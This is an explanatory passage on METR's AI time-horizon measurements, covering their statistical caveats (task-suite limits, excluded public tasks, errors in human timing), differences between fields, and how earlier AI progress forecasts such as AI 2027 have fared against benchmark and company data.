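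### The end of the task suite

Only 5 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take people 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Near that limit, a model's 50% horizon depends heavily on the rest of the curve, which produces some odd results.

In its March 2026 note, METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model had failed some of these tasks, yet the improved record lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so the predicted success rate fell to 50% at a longer task length.

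A few tasks can also have a large effect on a model's measured horizon. Opus 4.6's fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when the publicly available tasks were excluded, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public tasks in machine-learning research. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.

Errors in the recorded human times inflate the estimated horizons of models near the top of the suite, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times came out too high by chance. METR's rough correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though the size of this effect is very uncertain.

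Most of these adjustments lower the newest horizons more than the older ones, so they would also reduce the apparent growth rate. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 8 hours instead of 12, the published figure is 0.6 doublings too high, or about 11 weeks of growth at a doubling time of 131 days. An error of that size is small compared with seven years of growth, but it could matter a lot for detecting an acceleration over the last few months.

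Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues have since extended METR's tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. This is early evidence against the plateau that Ge and colleagues projected for mid-2026, although the new tasks make the results harder to compare with the old trend.

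The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. A forecaster who extends the trend to all of AI research assumes that progress on checkable tasks will carry over to the rest.

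AI time horizons differ greatly between fields. Kwa says that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software. If horizons in both fields double every four months, computer use by sight is about two years behind software.

### How earlier forecasts have done

Some recent progress was much faster than forecasters expected. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score at launch in July 2025 was about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. Between those dates, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced this tier from 50 problems to 43. If the errors were equally common among the problems that early models could solve, the first score should have been about 9%, so the revision explains little of the rise.

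The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Individual specialists also underestimated it. Mowshowitz's earlier post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's estimate of about 2 for Anthropic.

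Other forecasts predicted faster progress than has occurred. Naam shows that the original *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025, had models completing tasks several months long by late 2026, on a scale similar to METR's. A recent estimate from Anthropic's index put the task length for the best available models at 30 to 40 hours. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, has since revised its forecasts.

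Naam also compares the forecasts with data from inside AI companies. He estimates that AI can complete, with 80% reliability, real research tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons predicted from the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and someone who knows the project might finish it up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four for other causes, such as unclear instructions and work that is hard to check.

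Whether real-world progress is also slower depends partly on the reliability level. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026, agents' estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's formula to these four figures, using each range's geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours. This horizon doubled every five months, which is close to METR's trend, but it is much shorter than METR's.

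By the same calculation, the 80% horizon barely changed, rising from 13 minutes to 16. These figures are very rough because they require extending the curve far below the two-hour tasks in the data, but they are consistent with Naam's finding of slow growth at 80%. This evidence suggests that OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. A forecast of how often an agent will finish a day's work could therefore be about right even if a forecast of when people can stop checking its work is years too early.

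The *AI 2027* scenario has erred in both directions. The length of tasks that AI can complete has grown more slowly than in the scenario, but Mowshowitz notes that a twofold acceleration of AI research in October 2026 is several months ahead of its timeline.
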